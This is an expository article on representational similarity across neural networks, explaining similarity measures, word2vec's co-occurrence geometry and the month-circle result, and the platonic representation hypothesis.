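# Do training data fix the geometry of representations, and is that why different models converge?

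## What it means for two models to share a geometry

Neural networks turn their inputs into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and separately trained networks often arrange the vectors for the same things in the same pattern. The months of the year are the standard example. In several language models, the vectors for the twelve months lie around a circle in calendar order, with December next to January, although nobody built a calendar into any of the models. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists representations common across models among the universal phenomena that such a theory should address.

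One explanation, the data account, is that regularities in the training data largely fix the arrangement. Writing about months has much the same regularities wherever it comes from, so any competent learner would end up with the same arrangement. Testing this account requires a precise definition of "the same arrangement", and there are several to choose from.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) show in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that vectors for the months form a circle in two very different systems. The first is a set of word vectors they computed from 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia, using only counts of how often pairs of words appear near each other. The second is Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model with two billion parameters. They gave it the words "The month of the year is" followed by each month's name, and recorded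 the vector at the last token (a token is a word or piece of a word that a language model handles as one unit). In the Wikipedia vectors, May's position is distorted because "may" is also a verb, so the researchers left it out when they chose the axes of the plot. The prompt given to Gemma makes it clear that "May" means the month.

### Vectors, components and probes

A representation is the vector that a model assigns to an input or token. Some representations are embeddings, which come from a fixed table with one vector per word or token, whatever the sentence. Others are layer activations, which the network computes at each layer from the token and its context. The geometry of a set of representations is the distances and angles among its vectors, regardless of the choice of coordinate axes.

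Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 coordinates, so plotting them requires choosing which directions to show. Principal component analysis picks the direction along which the vectors spread out most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. The month circle appears in a plot of the first two principal components. Along each component, the months follow a Fourier mode, a sine or cosine wave of a single frequency. The first two waves each complete one cycle a year, and plotting a cosine against a sine of the same frequency traces a circle. Later pairs complete two cycles a year, then three, and so on, with shrinking amplitude.

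A linear probe is a weighted sum of a vector's coordinates, with the weights fitted to predict a property of the input. Karkada and colleagues fitted probes to predict the numerical year from the Wikipedia vectors for the years 1900 to 2020, using 60 years at a time and testing on the other 60. The probes could resolve dates more finely when they were allowed to use more Fourier modes. A probe that works on held-out examples shows that a weighted sum can extract the property from the vectors, but not that the model uses it.

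### Why the raw numbers do not line up

Maiorca (2026), in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, describes two image classifiers of comparable accuracy. One encodes a fluffy Persian cat as 512 numbers beginning 0.82, −0.34, 0.91, and the other as 2,048 numbers beginning −0.47, 0.65, −0.23. Subtracting one list from the other would be meaningless even if they had the same length, because the third number in one network doesn't correspond to the third number in the other. Shuffling the units of a layer, and their outgoing weights to match, leaves the network's behavior unchanged. Simple word embeddings can vary even more freely, because training only fits the dot products between word vectors to a table of word statistics, and rotating all the vectors together leaves every dot product unchanged.

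A small case makes this concrete. Suppose two models each place the four seasons on a circle, using two coordinates.

| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Model B | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, −0.8) | (0.8, −0.6) |

No season has the same vector in both models. The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. For spring and summer, model A gives 1×0 + 0×1 = 0, and model B gives 0.6×(−0.8) + 0.8×0.6 = 0. Computing the inner product for every pair of seasons produces the same table for both models.

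| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Summer | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Autumn | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Winter | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

This table is the Gram matrix, sometimes called the kernel. It determines every length, angle and distance in the set. The squared distance between two items, for example, is the sum of their diagonal entries minus twice the entry for the pair. Two sets of vectors with the same Gram matrix can differ only by a rotation or a reflection, and model B is model A rotated by about 53 degrees. The size of the matrix depends on the number of items, not the number of coordinates, so a network with 512 coordinates can be compared with one that has 2,048.

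### Grades of sameness

In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of the measures in use, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) define sameness by listing which changes to ignore. The strictest definition that matters here ignores rotations and reflections, and models A and B meet it. A slightly looser definition also ignores overall size, so a circle of radius 1 counts as the same as a circle of radius 5.

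A much looser standard counts two geometries as the same if an invertible linear map takes one to the other. Such a map can stretch some directions more than others but can't collapse any. Suppose model C is model A with its first coordinate tripled. Spring moves to (3, 0) and autumn to (−3, 0), while summer and winter stay where they were. The circle becomes an ellipse, and summer's nearest neighbour is now winter. A linear probe works as well on C as on A, because it can divide the first coordinate by three.

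The main argument for accepting this grade is that the next layer's weights can undo any invertible linear map applied to a layer, leaving the network's output unchanged. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) argued against it in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. They proved that a score which disregards all invertible linear maps cannot distinguish between representations once the vectors have at least as many coordinates as there are items, provided the items' vectors are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others). For example, some linear map will carry twelve independent month vectors in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions exactly onto any other twelve independent vectors, whether or not either set forms a circle. All models therefore match at this grade, but the match reveals nothing about how they arrange the months. Kornblith and colleagues also pointed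 out that training is sensitive to stretching, because gradient descent, the standard training procedure, learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most.

The choice of grade matters for the data account even in the simplest models. Word2vec, a method for learning word vectors, keeps one table for words and another for the contexts they appear in, and its objective constrains only the products between the two. Karkada and colleagues note that one can apply any invertible linear map to the first table and cancel it in the second. The objective alone therefore does not determine the distances between word vectors. They obtain a definite geometry by assuming a particular kind of random starting point, from which training keeps the two tables in balance. With a single table, the statistics fix the vectors up to rotation. So some of the geometry that people attribute to the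 data may come from the training procedure.

Another way to loosen the standard is to require only that the two models put distances in the same order. If spring is closer to summer than to autumn in one model, it must be in the other. Let model D be model A with spring and autumn raised by half a unit in a new third coordinate and summer and winter lowered by half a unit, which bends the flat ring into a saddle. Adjacent seasons are now 1.73 apart instead of 1.41, but opposite seasons are still 2 apart, so the order is preserved. No linear map turns model A into model D, because a linear map keeps a flat ring flat. Models C and D together show that the grades can't all be ranked from strictest to loosest, since a linear map can change the order of distances and a bend that no linear map reproduces can preserve it.

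An even looser standard requires only that each item have the same few nearest neighbours in both models, however differently the models arrange the items further away.

### How researchers measure it

Orthogonal Procrustes distance directly tests the strictest grade of shared geometry. It is the sum of the squared gaps that remain after rotating or reflecting the first set of vectors to lie as close as possible to the second (*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, 2021). A difference in size between the two sets adds to the distance unless both are first rescaled to a common size.

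Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for comparing networks, disregards rotation and overall size. Put the first model's vectors in the rows of a matrix X and the second model's in the rows of Y, with the items in the same order, and subtract each column's average. Then, with ‖·‖ for the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

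Equivalently, CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two models' centered Gram matrices, each written as a single long list. It runs from 0 to 1 and reaches 1 only when the two matrices are proportional. Every pair of items contributes, even if the two items are unrelated.

Representational similarity analysis comes from neuroscience, where researchers needed to compare brain recordings that share no coordinates. The method is to tabulate how similar or distant every pair of items is within each system, then correlate the two tables. The original version used a rank correlation, so it compares the order of the distances.

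Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN) tests the loosest grade. For each item i, find its k nearest neighbours in model A, call that set N_A(i), and do the same in model B. Then

mKNN(A, B) = the average over all items i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

where the bars count the neighbours that the two sets have in common. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, relied on this score, mostly with k = 10 among about a thousand items, to support their claim that networks trained on different data and for different purposes converge on a shared statistical model of reality. They preferred it to CKA partly because the exact similarity between an orange and Bill Gates may not matter much.

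Linear regression is the usual tool for measuring whether two models' representations are the same up to a linear map. It predicts each coordinate of one model as a weighted sum of the other's coordinates, and the score is the share of variance that the prediction captures. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) also contrasts regression with CKA and Procrustes distance. Kornblith and colleagues add that regression disregards linear maps only when they are applied to the predicting model, so the score can change when the two models swap roles.

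The seasons example shows how much these scores can differ. Each row compares model A with one of the other models, and the second and third scores use straight-line distances.

| Compared with model A | CKA | Rank correlation of distances | mKNN (k = 2) | Variance a linear fit from A explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model B (turned) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Model C (stretched) | 0.78 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |
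| Model D (bent) | 0.94 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |

Model C matches model A perfectly by one standard and is unrelated to it by another. Saying that two models are "90 per cent similar" therefore means little unless the reader knows which score was used.

Model stitching asks a more practical question. Take the first k layers of network f and the later layers of network g, and join them with a small fitted map h, usually linear plus a constant:

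F = f₁ → … → f_k → h → g_{k+1} → … → g_m

Both networks stay frozen while h is trained. If the hybrid performs nearly as well as g did, then f's representation contains what g's later layers need, and a linear map can extract it. The map h matters a great deal, since image classifiers joined without one misclassified more than 99 per cent of images in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014). Stitching allows about as much freedom as linear regression does, but the test is performance on a task. Two networks can pass with visibly different distances among their items, as models A and C would.

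### Early history

The first systematic work on this question predates large language models and used image classifiers. Lenc and Vedaldi replaced the first convolutional layer of AlexNet with that of another network, using a fitted stitching layer to connect them, and the error rate stayed at 43 per cent. Swapping all five convolutional layers raised the error to 50 per cent when the donor network had trained on the same photographs, and to 65 per cent when it had trained on pictures of places, so both depth and training data mattered. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four networks that differed only in their random starting weights and paired individual units by how closely their activity correlated. Some units in the first layer had near-perfect counterparts in another network, while the best match for others had a correlation of only about 0.3. Groups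 of units tended to span the same subspaces in different networks but with different axes, as one would expect if networks share a geometry but not a coordinate system. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) conjectured that similar features, and similar circuits of weights connecting them, form across models and tasks, which they called universality. They had found curve detectors in four vision networks, but they called the conjecture speculative and their evidence for it anecdotal.

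### The data account as an argument

The data account adds a cause to this record of agreement. Set out in steps, it runs as follows.

1. Different models train on data in which a given concept has nearly the same statistics.
2. Those statistics fix the geometry that an ideal learner would give the concept.
3. Real learners reach that geometry, or come close to it, whatever their design.
4. So separately trained models converge.
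5. So findings about one model's representations hold for others.

Researchers have proved step 2 under stated assumptions. Karkada and colleagues derive the month circle from the fact that how often two months appear together depends, to a good approximation, only on how far apart they are in the year. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the result from shifts along a calendar or a map to much more general kinds of symmetry, and recovers the month circle as a special case. Karkada and colleagues' theorems apply to word embedding models, but their evidence for large language models is a close match between prediction and measurement. Step 3 is therefore an empirical claim about systems that do far more than count word pairs.

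Step 4 could also be true for some other reason. Most current language models share a basic design and similar training methods, and either could produce agreement even if the data contributed little. To separate these causes, researchers have to change the data while keeping the design and training methods fixed, or the reverse, because a match between two models is consistent with any of them.

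Step 5 requires more than the first four steps establish. Klabunde and colleagues warn that networks with similar-looking representations can still produce different outputs. Even when two models' geometries match perfectly, a researcher must find the rotation between them before using a tool built for one on the other. In model A, a probe that returns the second coordinate measures how summery a season is, giving summer 1, winter −1, and spring and autumn 0. Model B has an identical Gram matrix, but the same probe gives spring its highest score there.

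## How word statistics can fix the shape of embeddings

Word embedding models are the simplest case in which word statistics could fix the geometry of representations. Word2vec and similar models learn only from how often pairs of words appear near each other, so any shape in their vectors must come from those counts or from the training procedure. The models are also simple enough that researchers can calculate the learned vectors from the counts.

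### From counts to vectors

Let P_i be the probability that a word drawn from a text is word i, and P_ij the probability that a pair of nearby words is i and j. Karkada and colleagues treated words as nearby if they stood at most 16 words apart, and gave closer pairs more weight. If writers chose each word independently of the others, P_ij would equal P_i P_j. The normalized co-occurrence matrix, M*, has one row and one column for every word and records how far each pair departs from that baseline:

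M*_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½ (P_ij + P_i P_j))

Pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of P_ij / (P_i P_j), is an older measure of the same thing. The two measures are nearly equal for pairs that occur about as often as chance predicts, but differ for pairs that occur much more or much less often.

| How often the pair occurs | M* | PMI |
|---|---|---|
| Never | −2 | −∞ |
| Half as often as chance predicts | −0.67 | −0.69 |
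| As often as chance predicts | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 times as often | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Twice as often | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Ten times as often | 1.64 | 2.30 |

M* comes out of word2vec's training objective. Training raises the inner product z of two words' vectors when the words appear together in the text, and lowers it when the procedure draws the same two words at random for comparison. For words i and j, the average loss is

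P_ij log(1 + e^(−z)) + P_i P_j log(1 + e^z)

which is smallest when z equals the pair's PMI. But 10,000 words that share 200 coordinates can't satisfy every pair at once, so the outcome depends on which compromises training makes. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) worked this out in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*. They replaced each logarithm with its quadratic approximation around z = 0, after which the loss is, apart from a constant,

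(P_ij + P_i P_j) (z − M*_ij)² / 8

They also reweighted the word pairs so that every pair has the same factor in front, much as word2vec by default skips many occurrences of very common words. Training then amounts to finding vectors whose inner products come as close as possible to the entries of M*.

The best solution uses the eigenvectors of M*. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, here one per word, that multiplication by the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. With eigenvectors φ₁, φ₂, … in order of decreasing eigenvalue λ₁, λ₂, …, the vector for word i is

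w_i = (√λ₁ φ₁(i), √λ₂ φ₂(i), …, √λ_d φ_d(i))

where d is the number of coordinates in the model. The inner product of two such vectors is λ₁ φ₁(i) φ₁(j) + λ₂ φ₂(i) φ₂(j) + … up to the d-th term, and M*_ij is the same sum over all the eigenvectors. So if no eigenvalue is negative, a model with enough coordinates has M* as its Gram matrix, and a smaller model has the closest approximation that its size allows. Since a Gram matrix determines geometry up to rotation and reflection, the counts determine the geometry.

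The simplifications reduce accuracy only slightly in practice. Karkada, Simon and colleagues tested several sets of vectors, all from two billion words of Wikipedia, on analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to what?" Word2vec's own vectors gave the right answer 68.0 per cent of the time, and vectors calculated directly from M* did so 66.3 per cent of the time. Vectors calculated in the same way from the PMI matrix were right only 8.4 per cent of the time, even though PMI and M* barely differ for most of the table above. The PMI vectors do badly because of the table's first row, where two words almost never occur together. PMI approaches minus infinity for such pairs, and a least-squares fit then uses much of its capacity on them.

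When training starts from very small random vectors, the model learns the eigenvectors one at a time, beginning with the largest eigenvalue. Stopping early therefore has the same effect as giving the model fewer coordinates. Karkada, Simon and colleagues derived this result and found that it matched experiments well, but left a fully rigorous proof to future work.

### Why the months form a circle

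Finding the eigenvectors of M* generally takes a computer. For the months, we can find them by hand if we assume that the co-occurrence of two months, relative to chance, depends only on how far apart they are in the year. January and March then have the same entry in M* as June and August, or November and January. This property is called translation symmetry, because moving both months along the calendar by the same amount leaves their entry unchanged.

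Write C(s) for the entry that all pairs of months s steps apart have in common, counting around the year so that C(11) = C(1). The rows and columns of M* that belong to months form a 12 × 12 block in which each row is the row above it, shifted one place to the right. Mathematicians call such a matrix circulant, and its eigenvectors are always waves. To see why, number the months m = 0 to 11 and take the wave cos(2πnm/12), which completes n cycles a year. Multiplying it by the block gives, at month m,

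Σ_s C(s) cos(2πn(m + s)/12)

Each cosine in the sum equals cos(2πnm/12) cos(2πns/12) − sin(2πnm/12) sin(2πns/12). The sine terms cancel, because s months forward and s months back have the same C but opposite sines. What remains is the original wave multiplied by a constant, which is its eigenvalue:

λ_n = Σ_s C(s) cos(2πns/12)

The sine wave with n cycles a year has the same eigenvalue as the cosine wave, so the two have equal amplitude in the embeddings. Their two coordinates place month m at (r cos(2πnm/12), r sin(2πnm/12)), where r = √(λ_n/6). For n = 1, the months lie on a circle in calendar order, 30 degrees apart. For n = 2, they are 60 degrees apart and go around the circle twice. There are five such pairs, plus a wave that alternates between +1 and −1 and a constant that subtracting the average month vector removes.

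All of this holds whatever the form of C, but the form determines which circle is largest. If C repeated every six months, the n = 1 waves would vanish and January would land exactly on July. A plot of the first two principal components shows the months in calendar order because C falls as months get further apart. Karkada and colleagues found that it falls roughly exponentially in the Wikipedia counts, except in the entries that pair a month with itself. This exception doesn't matter, because adding the same amount to every diagonal entry adds that amount to every eigenvalue without changing the eigenvectors or their order.

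An exponential C also gives a formula for the sizes of the circles. Put the year on a scale of length 2, so that one month is 1/6, and let co-occurrence fall as e^(−distance/σ). The distances to earlier and later years count as well, because a sentence with "April" and "January" may mean the January before or the one after. When many equally spaced words share the scale, the squared amplitude of the n-th pair of waves is

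a_n² = 2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)

For example, if σ = 0.5, which corresponds to three months, the numerator is 1 and the first pair has a squared amplitude of 1 / (1 + 0.25 × 9.87) = 0.288. With only twelve words, the exact values are slightly larger.

| Cycles a year | Squared amplitude, many words | Squared amplitude, twelve words | Share of the twelve months' total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.288 | 0.298 | 56% |
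| 2 | 0.092 | 0.102 | 19% |
| 3 | 0.043 | 0.054 | 10% |

A flat plot of the circle would therefore leave out almost half of the variation among the months. The third principal component adds a wave that completes two cycles a year. This wave raises two opposite parts of the ring and lowers the parts between them, bending the ring into a saddle, as happened with the ring of seasons in model D.

Historical years don't wrap around, since 2020 isn't next to 1700. The eigenvectors are still waves (the cosines shifted to average zero), but because the scale has ends, sines and cosines no longer pair up with equal strength and their frequencies are no longer whole numbers. With σ = 0.5 again, the first three waves complete about 0.73, 1.11 and 1.62 cycles between the first year and the last. Plotting the first two against each other gives an open, curved line, and the later waves add smaller and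 faster ripples to it. In the Wikipedia embeddings, the line departs from this prediction with kinks at the two world wars. Wikipedia has so many articles about those years that their co-occurrences depend on more than distance in time, which breaks the symmetry the prediction relies on.

### Removing the months' co-occurrences

The derivation relies on the month block of M* and assumes enough coordinates to reproduce it. Karkada and colleagues tested what happens when neither condition holds. They set P_ij equal to P_i P_j for every pair of months, which sets the whole block to zero, and then calculated embeddings with 1,000 coordinates for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The edited entries no longer showed that January occurs with February more than with July. The months still formed a circle in the right order (again leaving May out when choosing the axes), and their inner products closely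 matched the deleted values.

The information survives in the rest of the vocabulary. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", and the reverse holds for "beach" and "hurricane". An eigenvector's value for any word is a weighted sum over all the words it co-occurs with:

φ(i) = (1/λ) Σ_j M*_ij φ(j)

Zeroing the month block removes twelve terms from the sum for December. The terms for "ski" and every other seasonal word remain, and they pull December toward the winter side of the circle.

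Karkada and colleagues turned this idea into a model with a latent variable, a hidden quantity that influences many words at once. Here it is the time of year, t. Each seasonal word i has its own peak time t_i and occurs with probability

P(i | t) = P(i) (1 + g(t − t_i))

where g is highest at zero and falls off on both sides. If words occur independently once the time of year is given, averaging over the year yields P_ij = P_i P_j (1 + K(t_i − t_j)), where K depends only on the gap between the two peaks. Translation symmetry, which the earlier derivation had to assume, follows from the model.

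The model also explains why the deletion does so little damage. The eigenvalue of the once-a-year wave is a sum over all seasonal words, so it grows in proportion to their number. The deletion changes only 12 rows of 12 entries, none larger than 2 in size, so it can't move any eigenvalue by more than 24, however large the vocabulary is. With enough seasonal words, the leading eigenvectors hardly change. The zeros must then appear in eigenvectors with smaller eigenvalues, which a model with 1,000 coordinates leaves out. A model with enough coordinates to match all of M* would also reproduce the zeros, so in this case the smaller model preserves the calendar better. The proof applies in the limit of a growing vocabulary, and the Wikipedia experiment indicates that 25,000 words are enough.

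Further tests support the explanation. With the month block still at zero, the months came out in the right order when the vocabulary was just the twelve months and ten seasonal words, but not when the number words "one" to "seventeen" replaced the seasonal words. The researchers had picked the seasonal words by how closely their vectors followed the cycle of the month vectors, so the choice relied on the calendar. But random words also reduced the error, though more slowly.

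For the data account, the result means that the shape doesn't depend on a particular set of sentences. Two corpora could differ considerably in how they mention months together and still produce the same circle, as long as both discuss skiing in winter and beaches in summer. But the experiment edited a table of co-occurrence counts. Deleting the sentences that mention months together would also remove each month's co-occurrences with the other words in them, and Karkada and colleagues did not train a language model on text with those sentences removed.

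### Analogies, trees and other symmetries

Analogies had already shown the same kind of robustness. In many embeddings, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", even after the pairs that exemplify the relation, such as king and queen, are removed from the corpus. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) explains both facts with a model in which each word has a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or female, and each attribute multiplies the chance of co-occurrence by its own factor. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the PMI matrix has one term per attribute and its main eigenvectors record the attributes. Going from "man" to "woman" then shifts a vector by the same amount as going from "king" to "queen", and the four words form a parallelogram. The shift reflects every word with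 those attributes, so removing a few pairs hardly changes it.

Categories nested within categories produce a different shape. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) studies them using WordNet, a database that links English words by "is a" relations (an owl is a bird, a bird is an animal). On average, M* falls roughly exponentially with the number of links between two words. Nava and Wyart proved that if M* is positive, depends only on that number, and decreases as it grows, the leading eigenvectors split the tree of categories from the top down. In a small tree of organisms, the first eigenvector is nearly constant, the second separates animals from plants, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. Symmetry again explains the pattern. Swapping the two branches below any word leaves M* unchanged, so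 the eigenvectors that separate those branches take opposite values on them, and taller branches produce larger eigenvalues. Nava and Wyart found the pattern in word2vec embeddings and in the vectors that Gemma 2B, another small Google model, uses to score possible next tokens. Splits at the same level blur into one another because individual word pairs deviate from the average.

In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan and colleagues stated their general theorem in terms of groups. A group is a set of transformations that one can combine and undo, such as the twelve shifts of the calendar. Suppose that exactly one transformation in a group carries any given word of a family to any other, and that applying the same transformation to two words never changes their entry in M*. Then, according to the theorem, the coordinates of the embeddings are entries of the group's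 irreducible representations. These are sets of matrices that multiply in the same way as the transformations combine, and that don't break down into smaller sets (they are unrelated to a model's representations). For calendar shifts, each matrix is a single complex number, whose real and imaginary parts are the cosine and sine waves of the month circle. For rotations and reflections of a polygon, where the order of two transformations matters, some of the matrices are two by two. A companion theorem covers words that correspond to points on a sphere and co-occur according to the angle between them. Their coordinates are spherical harmonics, the equivalent on a sphere of sines and cosines on a circle. In each case the symmetry determines which functions can appear in the coordinates, and the text determines how strongly each one appears.

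### What should match across models

When two embedding models learn from different texts that share a symmetry, how closely their geometry matches depends on the type of scale. For a cyclic scale such as the months, the symmetry alone fixes the frequencies of the waves and the spacing of the words along them. The relative sizes of the circles and their order also depend on how C falls with distance, so they match only as far as the two texts agree on that. The sizes can still be similar when the agreement is loose. Under the many-words formula, the second circle has 56 per cent of the first one's radius when σ is three months and 52 per cent when σ is six. On an open scale such as historical years, σ also affects the frequencies.

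Word statistics don't fix the shape's rotation or reflection, so January may sit anywhere on the circle and the months may run in either direction. The shape also depends on the number of coordinates, because the waves of the calendar share them with every other pattern in the vocabulary. A small model may have only enough coordinates for the flat circle, where a larger one also has the saddle and further ripples. The overall size of the shape is harder to predict than its proportions. In the Wikipedia data, about as many eigenvalues of M* are negative as positive, contrary to the simplest version of the theory, and Karkada and colleagues report that their formulas get the relative amplitudes right but usually not the absolute ones.

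A different training objective can remove the circle. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) trained autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. One with 1,000 hidden units and a vocabulary of 10,000 words arranged the months in a circle. But when small autoencoders had enough hidden units to reconstruct their input almost perfectly, they gave each feature its own direction at right angles to the others, and the cyclic pattern in the data no longer appeared in the weights. The extra hidden units let these autoencoders reconstruct their input without using the co-occurrences, whereas extra coordinates in word2vec make the vectors reproduce the co-occurrences more exactly. The statistics therefore fix a shape only in combination with a training objective and a limit on the model's size.

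These theorems do not cover large language models, but there are two reasons to expect the models' representations to have shapes like the calculated ones. First, according to earlier work cited by Karkada and colleagues, language models learn the statistics of word pairs before more complicated patterns, and may build the rest on them. Second, *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) finds that in real language models, attention, the operation by which layers move information between tokens, correlates strongly with co-occurrence statistics when averaged over a corpus. Attention could therefore carry those statistics into the layer activations.

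Language models also do things that a table of word pairs can't explain. Gemma 2 2B places the word "May" off the circle when it appears alone, and the distortion persists through all the layers. The distortion fades from layer to layer if "May" appears in a sentence that makes clear it is a month. Some departures come from the model's design. Gemma 2 2B reads a year as separate digits, so it gives similar vectors to 1735, 1835 and 1935, even though they are a century apart.

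## The platonic representation hypothesis and its argument

According to the data account, models agree because of the statistics of their training data. Huh and colleagues, who opened the current debate in 2024, traced the agreement further back, to the world that the data describe. According to their platonic representation hypothesis, networks with different training objectives, datasets and modalities (kinds of data, such as images or text) are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows that objects outside cast on the wall; the training data correspond to the shadows. A photograph of a dog and a sentence about the dog are two projections of the same event, and a model that learns enough from either should come to represent that event.

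An older idea, the Anna Karenina scenario, is that all networks that perform well represent their inputs in the same way. In principle, this shared representation could have little to do with reality. Huh and colleagues add that it represents the joint distribution of the events that generate the data, and that models represent this distribution more closely as they grow and train on more data and more tasks.

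*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* compared vision models with language models because stronger models trained on the same data may become more alike only because they have learned more of that dataset's quirks. Agreement between models trained on different datasets is better evidence of a shared world, and agreement across modalities is better still, according to the project history in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026). Phillip Isola, the project's senior researcher, told the magazine that vision and language models align because "they're both shadows of the same world".

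### From events to a shared kernel

Huh and colleagues use a mathematical argument about an idealized world to propose one candidate for the shared representation. The world is a sequence of discrete events. An observation function turns each event into a picture, a sentence or some other measurement. The function is one-to-one, meaning that an event always produces the same observation and no two events produce the same one.

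The learner is contrastive. It sees pairs of observations, some that occurred close together in time and some that the training procedure drew independently, and it learns to tell which are which. Let P(a, b) be the probability that observations a and b occur within a given window, P(a) the probability of a alone, and p the share of training pairs that really occurred together. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the pair (a, b) really occurred together are

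p P(a, b) / ((1 − p) P(a) P(b))

The learner bases its answer on the inner product of the two vectors, f(a) and f(b). Its training loss is smallest when the inner product equals the logarithm of these odds:

⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + log [p / (1 − p)] = PMI(a, b) + c

The constant c does not affect the geometry, because it cancels when one computes distances from the Gram matrix. Huh and colleagues derive the same result for another common objective, in which the learner must pick the true neighbour from among decoys.

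The assumption about observations extends the argument from one modality to all of them. Suppose dawn makes up 10 per cent of events and birdsong 20 per cent, and the two occur together with probability 0.06, three times as often as if they were independent. If a camera turns each event into its own picture, the two pictures also occur together with probability 0.06. The same is true of a diarist's sentences if the diarist always uses the same sentence for an event and a different one for each other event. The PMI is therefore log 3 = 1.10 for the events, the pictures and the sentences. A learner trained only on pictures and another trained only on sentences arrive at the same Gram matrix, apart from the constant, and so at the same geometry.

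Inner products can reproduce a table of PMI values exactly only if adding some constant to every entry gives a table with no negative eigenvalues. Huh and colleagues prove that this holds in a sufficiently smooth world, where different events never co-occur more often than chance predicts, all pairs of different events have nearly the same PMI, and each event recurs near itself often enough. These conditions become very hard to meet as the number of events grows. With 1,000 events, if co-occurrence relative to chance varies by 10 per cent among pairs of different events, each event must co-occur with itself about 10⁴¹ times as often, relative to chance, as the least frequent pair does.

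Huh and colleagues call the condition somewhat strict and note that models can converge without reproducing the table exactly. Tables that fail the condition may still work. But the related matrix M* for Wikipedia has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, and adding a constant to every entry can remove at most one negative eigenvalue. Real learners therefore approximate their target, and two learners will match only if they approximate it in similar ways.

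### Colour in pictures and in words

Huh and colleagues tested the idea on colours. From CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, they estimated how often pairs of colours occur within four pixels of each other, and computed the PMI of each pair. They treated every colour as a separate symbol, so its numerical code could not affect the result. For text, they put 20 English colour words into short sentences such as "This color is red" and recorded the vectors from two language models. They then arranged the colours from each source in three dimensions so that distances matched the measured dissimilarities as closely as possible.

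After rotation, reflection and rescaling, the layouts from images and from text looked roughly alike. Both also resembled CIELAB, a colour space designed to make equal distances look like equal differences. Huh and colleagues did not fit a linear map from the word vectors to the colour space, because with only 20 words such a map could easily have made them match.

The study supports the argument, but colour is a favourable case because colours vary along only three dimensions and colour words name something that pixels show directly. The text representations also came from trained language models, not from PMI in a corpus, so the comparison does not isolate co-occurrence as the cause of the layout in both modalities.

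### Three pressures towards agreement

The proof describes an ideal learner with unlimited data. Huh and colleagues name three pressures that could push real networks in the same direction. The first is the number of tasks, because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. A network that only has to tell cats from dogs could rely on ear shape, but one that must also judge breed, posture and distance has fewer ways to succeed. Each additional training example narrows the options further, and a broad objective such as predicting the next word includes many tasks at once.

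Model capacity, the range of functions that a network can compute, could have a similar effect. If there is a best representation, two large networks can both reach it, while two small ones may be unable to express it and end up with different substitutes. Training also favours simple fits to the data, and Huh and colleagues suggest that this bias gets stronger as networks grow. That could keep large networks similar even though they can fit the same data in more ways. Some of the bias comes from deliberate measures such as weight decay, which keeps the weights small, and some appears without them.

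Capacity and the bias towards simplicity are properties of the learner and do not depend on the statistics of the data. The pressure from many tasks depends partly on those statistics, because the examples supply constraints, and partly on the objective, which the designers choose. All three support step 3 of the data account, that real learners come close to the geometry of an ideal one. But they give no reason to think that models converge on the structure of the world rather than that of the corpus. Large networks with a bias towards simplicity should also converge if they train only on fairy tales. Huh and colleagues connect simplicity to reality by also assuming that the fundamental laws of nature are simple functions.

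"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also acknowledges influences on convergence other than data. Researchers often try to build systems that reason as people do, and they favour designs that run well on existing hardware. Both habits would make models more alike.

### The text or the world

In both the hypothesis and the data account, a learner's inner products approach PMI or a close relative of it. The data account requires only that two corpora have similar statistics, while the hypothesis also requires those statistics to match the statistics of events in the world. If observations correspond one-to-one with events, the corpus and world statistics are equal by definition, so they can differ only where that assumption fails.

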